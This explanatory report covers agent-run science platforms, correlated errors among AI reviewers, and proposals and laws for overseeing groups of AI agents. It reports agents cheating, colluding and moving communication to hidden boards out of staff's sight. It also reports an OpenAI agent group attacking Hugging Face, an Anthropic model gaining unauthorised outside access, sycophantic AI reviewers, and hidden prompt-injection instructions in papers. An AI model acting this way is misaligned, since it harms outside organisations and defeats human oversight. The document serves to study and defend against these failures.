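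Discussion achieved little on another problem, in which the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how small the overlap between two kinds of sets can be. The organisers' own agents had found what was then the best known answer. By mid-April, more than ten other agents had submitted 22 solutions and opened 37 discussion threads without beating it, though a separate system, SimpleTES, later did.

People also helped with some of the results. An agent called ClaudeExplorer found a record solution to a problem about how strongly a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. Together AI says a student worked closely with the agent, making suggestions while it wrote the code. The site does not require agents to name their owners, so for many submissions nobody can tell how much a person contributed.

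By May the organisers counted 11 records, which vary a lot in importance. On a problem about packing circles into a rectangle, the score rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. The gain that looks largest, from 0.92129 to 0.99490, was on a problem related to prime numbers. The organisers describe all 11 as better than any previous human or AI solution, but acknowledge that people already had much better answers to the prime-number problem. Mathematicians proved in 1896 that the quantity the agents were estimating is exactly 1.

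Still, the kissing-number result is more reliable than anything from Agent4Science or ClawInstitute, because the verifier checked it, so its validity does not depend on whether other agents liked it. Agents searched so hard for better scores that the organisers repeatedly had to close gaps in the verifier that let invalid solutions through. Once the verifier was sound, an agent could get a better score only by finding a better solution, which was what the organisers wanted.

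Few research questions come with such a program. Bianchi and colleagues do not yet know whether their approach would work in fields like computational biology, where checking an answer is harder. When an agent posts a new theory on Agent4Science, no program verifies it, so other agents' reviews are the only check on the site.

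## When review by other agents catches errors

Several platforms rely on agents to review one another's papers when no program can check an answer. AI reviewers find real faults, and in one large study the best of them outscored good human reviewers. But AI reviewers also tend to miss the same faults as each other, so adding more of them helps less than expected. The three platforms described here have different rules for accepting a paper, and none has yet shown that its reviews catch errors.

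### Three rules for accepting a paper

ClawReview has the simplest rule. According to its README, each version of a paper stays under review until four agents have reviewed it and voted to accept or reject it. Three votes to accept are enough for acceptance, and two votes to reject send the paper back for revision. A person has to claim each agent through an email address and a GitHub account, so someone is accountable for it.

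On Moltbook, a post could become prominent without anyone having examined it. ClawReview's four reviews are meant to prevent that, but there is little evidence of how well they work. The March announcement, *ClawReview* (ULudo, 2026), presented the site as an experiment and drew one point and no comments. Nobody has published a comparison of the site's verdicts with experts' verdicts.

ClawdLab relies on fixed roles and evidence. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, describe how they designed it in response to Moltbook's failures. Agents work in small labs. Scouts search the literature, analysts run computations, critics look for faults and synthesizers write up the results. The site stops them from doing each other's jobs. A *principal investigator*, also an agent, leads the lab. A finished task then goes through these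 steps:

1. Any member can file a critique that names specific faults. The lab has to resolve it before a vote can take place.
2. The principal investigator checks the evidence with outside tools, such as a program that predicts how a protein folds.
3. The principal investigator opens a vote, and a strict majority decides.

Extra accounts could easily inflate votes on Moltbook. In ClawdLab, extra accounts alone cannot get a false result accepted, because only the principal investigator can open a vote, but they could still vote down a sound result. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest principal investigator could accept work without evidence. Their safeguard is a public log, but someone has to read it to notice the problem.

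A critique can delay a vote, but nobody has to file one. In Weidener and colleagues' example of a lab that studies errors in protein databases, a principal investigator, a scout and a synthesizer produce a summary without a critic. As of February 2026, only the developers' own agents had used the site, so its defences against outsiders were untested.

P2PCLAW promised the strictest check. Its launch text, reproduced in Feedbagel's *P2PCLAW*, offered "Not LLM review. Real Lean 4 proof." *Lean* is a language for writing proofs precisely enough that a small program, the *kernel*, can check every step. Whether a paper passed would therefore not depend on any reviewer's opinion.

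Angulo de Lafuente, Sharma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *OpenCLAW-P2P v7.0* that the site's Lean check is "structural, not semantic" and that full checking is future work. Most problems with a paper lead only to a warning. The site's validation blocks a paper only if the title is shorter than five characters, the content is missing or the text has fewer than 30 words.

The main barrier a paper faces is an exam for the agent that wrote it. The exam has eight questions and a pass mark of 60%, and a program marks many of the answers by looking for keywords. After a software fault lost 25 papers, the developers resubmitted them, which required a new exam for each. Fourteen passed on the first attempt, and the other 11 passed on the second with longer answers. The exam therefore seems to reward wordiness, and it reveals little about the papers.

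The site limits each agent to three exams an hour. To get around this, the developers used eight agent names, which later held the top eight places in the site's ranking. They only wanted to restore lost papers, but anyone could get around a per-agent limit the same way.

Language models then score each paper out of 10. Angulo de Lafuente and colleagues found that these scores were 1.5 to 2 points too high, so the site multiplies each one by 0.82 and adds 0.5. This turns an 8 into about 7.1 but doesn't change the order of the papers, so a bad paper that scored above a good one stays above it. By May the site had 14 real agents, 23 simulated ones and about 50 papers, and nobody had compared its scores with human experts' scores.

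### A worked example of correlated errors

All three platforms use several agents to judge a piece of work, which helps less when the agents' errors are correlated.

Suppose that a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time, and that the flaw is caught if even one reviewer reports it. If three reviewers miss flaws independently, all three miss one with probability

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

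Now suppose that in half of all papers the reviewers share the same blind spots and act as one, so that they all catch the flaw or all miss it. In the other half they are still independent. The probability that all three miss the flaw is then

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ ≈ 16%.

With ten reviewers instead of three, the second term almost disappears but the first stays at 15%, so the failure rate falls by little more than one percentage point.

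The example assumes that every reviewer is equally good, that nobody raises false alarms and that one report is enough. ClawReview's rule is less strict, because a paper can be accepted with one vote against it. If each reviewer who misses the flaw votes to accept the paper, at least three of four will accept it about 8% of the time when they are independent and 19% when they act as a single reviewer on half the papers.

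Authors can also resubmit rejected work. Even with independent reviewers, an author who submitted five versions without fixing the flaw would get one accepted about 35% of the time, if each version went to new reviewers who didn't know the earlier verdicts.

### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers measure shared mistakes with an *error correlation*. It is 0 if one model's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same cases. In the example above it is 0.5. For *n* reviewers with an average correlation ρ, the number of independent reviewers whose votes would carry as much information is

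*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, three reviewers are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is ever worth more than two.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If the errors were independent, any two models would both be wrong on about 0.6% of the answer pairs. They were both wrong on about 5%, which is 7.7 times as often.

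Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The predicted figure was about 94% if the models' errors were independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected with independent errors. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these mistakes may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

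Two other studies used the same measure. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and prompts for judging product labels in online shops. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) examined forecasting agents that all ran on the same model.

| Study | Judges or forecasters | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
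| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of models and prompts | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 agents on one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |

A panel with a low number in the last column can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any one of them did alone. The ten forecasting agents together did no better than a single agent. They got 67.6% of their forecasts right, compared with 70.2% for the single agent, a difference within the margin of error.

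Majority voting can also reject a correct answer that some of the panel gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. This supports ClawdLab's rule that a lab must resolve a critique and cannot outvote it, though the lab still has to recognise which objections are good.

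More accurate models may still miss each other's errors, because they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors coincided.

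Some of this agreement may occur because certain questions mislead everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of how similar models are depend on which models and questions researchers choose. This matters for explaining the agreement, but less for someone relying on the reviews, because a flaw that misleads every reviewer goes undetected whatever the cause.

Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but the weak models also make more errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. Its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, up from 90.0%, but GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own.

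### AI reviewers on real papers

In October 2025, the Agents4Science conference, which is separate from the Chicago forum with almost the same name, tried AI reviewers on papers written mainly by AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each gave every complete paper a score from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48.

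The three models differed widely in how generous they were:

| Reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini was sometimes *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered authors instead of judging their work. It called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable results. Because the threshold applied to the average score, one generous reviewer could get a paper past it, as with scores of 3, 3 and 6.

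An informal re-analysis, *can ai replace human paper reviewers*, found that the three models disagreed widely on almost half the papers and that averaging their scores did not help. The blogger left the analysis to AI tools, so these findings are only a rough indication. Models that disagree on scores could still make correlated errors. For example, Gemini could score every paper two points higher than GPT-5 while both overlooked the same faulty equation.

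The AI reviewers caught real mistakes, including different values for the same statistic in one paper's text and table. But the conference organizers could not measure how many mistakes the reviewers missed, because nobody had planted known errors in the papers. Humans read only the papers that the AI reviewers had rated highly, so it is unclear how many good papers the AI reviewers turned down.

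A study of individual criticisms is more favourable to AI reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining all three, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as that human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had.

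The comparison favours the AI reviewers somewhat. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained almost nine on average. A reviewer who names only the five most serious faults will tend to have a better average per criticism. The journals had also eventually published all 82 papers, so the study doesn't test whether AI reviewers would stop a paper that shouldn't be published.

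The AI reviewers also repeated each other much more than the human reviewers did. Two AI reviews of the same paper overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviews. A second human reviewer therefore usually adds more new criticisms than a second AI. This may be partly because editors choose people with different expertise, whereas the three models had the same instructions.

Human review is not very consistent either. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees judged the same papers separately. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. An AI reviewer that disagrees with a human verdict is therefore not necessarily wrong.

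### Favouritism and hidden instructions

If AI reviewers favour text written by AI, reviews on a forum where agents write everything will be too lenient. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a mechanism that could cause this when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Wrong answers counted as right when both models had made the same mistake, so markers overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

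An AI reviewer could favour an AI author in the same way, simply because it finds the author's mistake convincing. The experiment did not test for a different bias, a preference for the style of AI-written text. Agents4Science could not test for that preference either, because it had no papers written mainly by people for comparison.

Authors can also try to manipulate AI reviewers through prompt injection. For example, a paper might include an instruction to recommend acceptance, written in white text on a white background, which a human reader would not notice. At Agents4Science, an automatic scan found attempts to influence the AI reviewers in two papers, and the organisers accepted neither.

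The true number may be higher than two, because a scan finds only the tricks it can recognise. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues do not report whether the instructions would have raised the scores. Such instructions are most dangerous when all the reviewers run on one model, because an instruction that deceives one will probably deceive the rest.

### When authors and reviewers collude

Agents can collude without manipulating a reviewer. On a hypothetical site with 100 agents, ten accept everything written by others in their group. If agents choose which papers to review, four members can review each of the group's papers and get them all accepted. If the site instead draws each paper's four reviewers at random from the other 99 agents, at least three will come from the group only about 0.2% of the time.

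One person could run all ten agents. ClawReview's README mentions no limit on how many of a paper's four reviewers may belong to one owner, and GitHub accounts are easy to create. P2PCLAW bars agents from examining their own submissions, but that rule does little when one operator can run several agents, as its developers' eight names show.

Reviews can reveal a collusion ring. If two agents always accept each other's papers while other reviewers usually reject those papers, the pattern should be investigated. Mutual acceptance alone is weak evidence of collusion, since two honest specialists in a small field may also like each other's work.

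Choosing reviewers at random does not help if all 100 agents run on the same model, because an author and a reviewer can both miss the same mistake even if neither favours the other. Nobody has yet documented a review ring on these platforms, but the platforms are so small and new that this is weak evidence that agents would not form one.

### What an outside check adds

An outside check is useful mainly because it makes different errors. In the worked example, ten AI reviewers miss 15% of the flaws. Adding a human editor who misses 30%, independently of the AI reviewers, lowers the combined rate to 4.5%. This one person therefore helps far more than the last seven AI reviewers did. The editor would be less useful if they read the AI reviews first and trusted them.

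At Agents4Science, a simple program checked every reference by searching for it on the web. It flagged at least one reference as not found in 56% of the complete submissions. An experiment is a stronger check because it tests the claim itself. AI-Archive is another site where agents publish and review papers. According to its page, AI-generated science "requires grounding in real experiments", and its developer now wants to connect the site to laboratories.

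Lean's kernel checks a proof with more certainty than any review can, but only as a proof of the exact statement it was given. For example, an agent asked to prove that a program never loses data could prove it for a program that never receives any, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) therefore adds a fresh reviewer after the proof has passed.

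*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) looks for such tricks in several stages. It checks that a proof adds no assumptions of its own, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to look for proofs that only appear to establish the statement, and includes a manual inspection of a random sample. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), human authors compare each claim in the text with what the kernel accepted. P2PCLAW would need similar checks even if its Lean check worked in full.

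### Good review for a bad purpose

Some evidence suggests that peer review directs agents' interaction well. In the follow-up study by ClawInstitute's founders, a team of agents did better when its members could criticise one another's proposals. But a bad idea can still influence other agents after a negative review. In Vaid's experiments, about a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. P2PCLAW publishes papers even when the judges score them poorly, so other agents can still build on them.

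Agents seem to correct each other best on claims they can test themselves. OpenAI's July agents dropped a wrong theory about crashes but kept their false belief about the scorer, which they could not check. Researchers could test ClawReview or ClawdLab directly by planting one known flaw in each of a hundred papers, then comparing the platform's reviews with those of a single agent given the same computing power.

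Even a platform that passed such a trial could help agents do harm, because reviewers usually check whether a result is correct, not whether anyone should pursue it. The July agents' vetoes and mutual checks did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. A ClawdLab team could in principle study how to make a virus resist a vaccine, and honest critics could improve that work at every step.

The platforms differ in how much people can intervene. On ClawReview, only the site's operators can reject work outright. In ClawdLab, people can watch, comment and suggest research, but they cannot vote or overrule the agents' decisions. Weidener and colleagues designed it this way to keep the agents independent.

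## Proposals and laws for keeping agent groups under human oversight

Before Moltbook opened, researchers had proposed ways for people to supervise large groups of agents. Most would change the agents' environment rather than the models, for example by adding identity checks or speed limits. Nobody has tested the full set on an open platform. Existing law mainly holds owners and model developers responsible, and the European Commission may soon open its first formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

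*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that checking each agent separately is not enough, because a group can have abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. The paper distinguishes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, agents with different goals come into conflict, or agents cooperate where people do not want them to. The July board at OpenAI is an example of unwanted cooperation, because the test was supposed to measure each agent separately. Training agents to be more cooperative could prevent some failures of the first two kinds but make unwanted cooperation worse.

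The most detailed plan comes from Google DeepMind. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that agents trade and work together in a closed market with controlled connections to the internet. They combine many safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes, and the combination works best if the safeguards fail in different circumstances. They acknowledge that many of these measures do not fully exist yet. Moltbook is not closed off in this way, but some of the measures could work on an open forum.

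### Tying each agent to an owner

Someone harmed by an agent needs to know whose agent it was. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as the company to contact. As *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out, the source became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose *identity binding*, which links an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. On a site like Moltbook, it could work as follows:

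1. The owner proves their identity to a trusted intermediary.
2. The intermediary gives the agent a credential that is hard to forge, and the agent attaches it to every post. Readers learn that somebody answers for the agent, but not who.
3. If the agent causes harm, an authorised body can ask the intermediary for the owner's name.

Car number plates work in much the same way. Tomašev and colleagues would also apply the rule to agents that other agents create, so an owner could not avoid it by having one agent launch another.

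Meta says it already has something similar. According to TechRound, Meta executive Vishal Shah wrote that Moltbook's team had established a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". But in June, Moltbook's front page listed only about 7% of registered agents as human-verified.

The main drawback of linking agents to their owners is the loss of privacy. An intermediary's list of owners would attract thieves, and Moltbook has already exposed about 35,000 email addresses. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. A permanent identifier would also make it easier for attackers to single out a valuable agent for prompt injection.

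Identity binding would let the site count a million agents run by one person as that person's, though it would not stop anyone from running that many. A determined cheater could still steal or rent other people's identities. An agent that breaks into a company with stolen credentials is also unlikely to present its own agent credential. Hugging Face could refuse all traffic without an agent credential, but that would shut out ordinary software, which has none.

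### Records that people can check

Posts on Moltbook could be secretly edited during the site's first four days, and OpenAI wiped its agents' earlier messages when it rebuilt the software store on 6 July. Tomašev and colleagues propose a log that agents and operators can add to but not alter. Each entry contains a *hash*, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If somebody changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone outside the platform should keep copies of the hashes, because an operator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all.

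For *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), researchers asked 23 experts what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain. The experts suggested including the agent's memory, when the agent used it, the agent's tools and how much autonomy it had. On Moltbook, posts alone would not be enough to tell copying from coincidence. A record of what each agent read would help. But an agent's memory can contain its owner's emails and passwords, and the experts warned that such reports could leak or that attackers could target the reporting system.

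People also cannot read that much text. One person spending a minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files on the July board would need about 29 working weeks. AI monitors would have to do most of the reading, and they can make mistakes, as the AI analysts of the July board did.

A complete log is also of little use if nobody can understand it. A platform could require agents to write in plain English, which would use more tokens, but they could still follow the rule while hiding messages in the text. Hammond and colleagues list this technique, steganography, among the ways agents might collude.

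### Reputation and deposits

Karma on Moltbook measures popularity, and people have inflated it. Tomašev and colleagues want reputation to depend on how an agent has behaved. They also suggest that an agent put down a deposit before taking on a task that could do serious harm. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or an insurance fund.

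Suppose that an owner keeps the proceeds of cheating even when caught. A deposit *D* then deters an owner who cares only about money if

*pD* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of losing the deposit and *G* is the gain from cheating. If cheating brings in $500 and the overseer catches one case in ten, the deposit has to exceed $5,000. A company could afford this more easily than a hobbyist with one honest agent.

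Deposits influence agents through their owners, so they do little when a group acts against its owner's wishes. A deposit would have given OpenAI another reason to watch the July agents, but the agents would still have had no obvious reason to stop.

Reputation is also weaker when identities are easy to create, because an owner can abandon an agent with a bad record and register another. A platform can respond by trusting newcomers very little, but this disadvantages honest ones. Badges don't guarantee trustworthiness either. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate.

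### Slowing the spread of messages

Suppose a post persuades each agent that reads it to pass it on to one new agent at every visit, so the number of affected agents doubles each time. If agents visit every half hour, the post spreads from one agent to 1,024 in five hours. If the site lets them visit only every four hours, this takes 40 hours. The post still spreads, but the limit gives people 35 more hours to notice it.

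Tomašev and colleagues propose tightening limits automatically when activity looks abnormal. Such a *circuit breaker* might first slow a few very active agents and, in an emergency, pause all non-essential activity. People would then have to work out what had happened before the agents could resume. Without that requirement, a pause would be of little use. The crash of OpenAI's software store in July acted as an accidental circuit breaker, but the company restarted the tests without dealing with the cause.

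Slowing everything also delays useful messages. A warning about a malicious skill would spread as slowly as the skill unless moderators gave it priority. If limits applied to each account, an owner with 88 agents, the average on Moltbook in January, would get 88 times the allowance of an owner with one. Limits on each owner would work better, but they require identity binding. Tomašev and colleagues also expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold. They therefore want some criteria to be secret and to change over time, but that would make it harder for honest owners to challenge a mistaken suspension.

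Another option is to charge for repetition. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent that adds text to a shared database pays a high fee if 95% of it duplicates existing entries and a low fee if it is new and verifiable. Such a fee might have discouraged the flood of token-minting posts on Moltbook. But it would also penalise an agent that repeats an experiment and confirms the result, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that repetition is sometimes desirable.

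### A way for agents to report one another

Agents may detect harm that no person or company can see. For example, if an owner runs an agent entirely on a home computer, only the agents and websites it deals with may be able to detect that it is stealing passwords. Chan and colleagues therefore propose letting agents file incident reports. Such a system needs a tool for sending reports, a filter for worthless ones and somebody with a duty to respond. Existing public databases of AI incidents accept reports only from people, and neither governments nor companies have committed to acting on them.

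There is little evidence on whether agents would use such a tool. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 was told how to report a faulty test, and it did so every time it saw a cheat accepted. But reporting a faulty test is easier than reporting a fellow agent. Hardly any of the July agents considered telling a human about the others, so agents would probably need training as well as a tool.

False alarms could also make the reports useless. Suppose agents have 100,000 exchanges a day, 20 of them harmful, and report 90% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive 18 justified reports and about 1,000 false ones. Attackers could file more false reports to distract investigators or get a competitor's agent suspended. Requiring reporters to identify themselves would help prevent this, but could deter agents' owners from allowing reports. Chan and colleagues point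 to aviation, where confidential reporting makes people more willing to describe mistakes.

### Would an approved channel replace the hidden ones?

All these measures fail if agents move somewhere nobody is watching. One response is to give them an approved place to talk. Chan and colleagues make a related proposal for websites, in which a site would open a separate channel for agents and attract them with looser rate limits than those on the human channel. If a harmful message began to spread, the site could close the agents' channel and keep the human one open. A message board could also attract agents by being faster and easier to search than a shared folder.

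An approved board might have worked for the harmless requests. The OpenAI agent that wanted a protein database file, for example, could have asked for it there. The July agents also made little effort to hide from people, so many of them might have used a board that staff could read. Staff would then have had a chance to see plans for the attack. However, even an approved board would have spoiled a test of what each agent could do alone.

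OpenAI suspects, but has not tested, that training its agents to work together through an official tool also encouraged them to work together unofficially. Closing channels alone does not work well either. When moderators deleted pages on the German wiki, an agent directed the others to a backup page, and agents at OpenAI built a new board soon after the company wiped the old one.

Owners may want secrecy even if their agents don't. Although Moltbook gave agents an approved place to talk, an agent called eudaemon_0 campaigned there for encrypted messaging, which its owner's app provided.

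No published experiment seems to have tested whether an approved channel reduces hidden communication. Researchers could give three groups of agents the same very hard tasks. The first group would have no message board, the second would have a monitored one, and the third would have a monitored one where staff also stopped agents that planned to cheat. Counting the messages each group left in shared folders would show whether agents prefer the approved channel and whether they still use it when revealing a plan to cheat gets them stopped.

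### Who is liable now

Meta changed Moltbook's terms within days of buying the site in March 2026, Digital Today reported. Owners are now "solely responsible" for what their agents do, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*. They are also responsible for what their agents fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

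The rule gives owners a reason to supervise their agents, but it also benefits Meta. Moltbook's instruction files have changed how agents behave, and an owner who never reads those files may still be held responsible for what the agent does. Because the terms are an agreement between Meta and its users, they cannot by themselves take away the rights of someone who never accepted them.

*The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article in a Casualty Actuarial Society magazine, treats it as settled that the law attributes an AI agent's actions to its owner, because no country recognizes agents as legal persons. Tech Policy Press' *The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, however, argues that if a prompt injection makes an agent send $500 in cryptocurrency to a stranger, probably nobody is liable under current US law and the money is gone.

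The two views can be reconciled. Attributing an agent's actions to its owner helps an outsider whom the agent has harmed, but not an owner harmed by a planted instruction, because the person who planted it may be impossible to find.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when a group causes harm. If one agent posts a bad idea, ten improve it and a hundred carry it out, each owner can say that their own agent did very little. Tomašev and colleagues suggest learning from company law, which can hold a firm liable as a whole. But a group of agents can form on a message board in a few hours, without the assets or registered address that a firm has. Responsibility was simpler to assign in the July attack because all the agents belonged to OpenAI.

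### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. These powers apply to companies that supply general-purpose models, but not to someone whose OpenClaw agent misbehaves on Moltbook.

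Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its *weights* (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers that run it. It can also order a company to switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A company accused of breaking the rules gets at least 21 days to respond in writing, and the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine.

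This is much more access than OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues, but the Commission has few people to use it. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the 140 staff at its AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, including Wijk. The Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

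That month, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily but that the office found these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

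As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the Commission could open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The legal dispute is about the Act's exemption for research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument has some support in the Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with risks that arise from development as well as from use.

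The exemption may also apply differently to OpenAI's two models. Most of the attacking agents used IM1, an internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, and OpenAI would find the exemption harder to claim for it if it was already on sale in Europe. If the lawyers' broad reading of the exemption prevails, the Commission would have little power over agent groups that form while a company is still developing a model. OpenAI's first message board appeared at that stage, during training.
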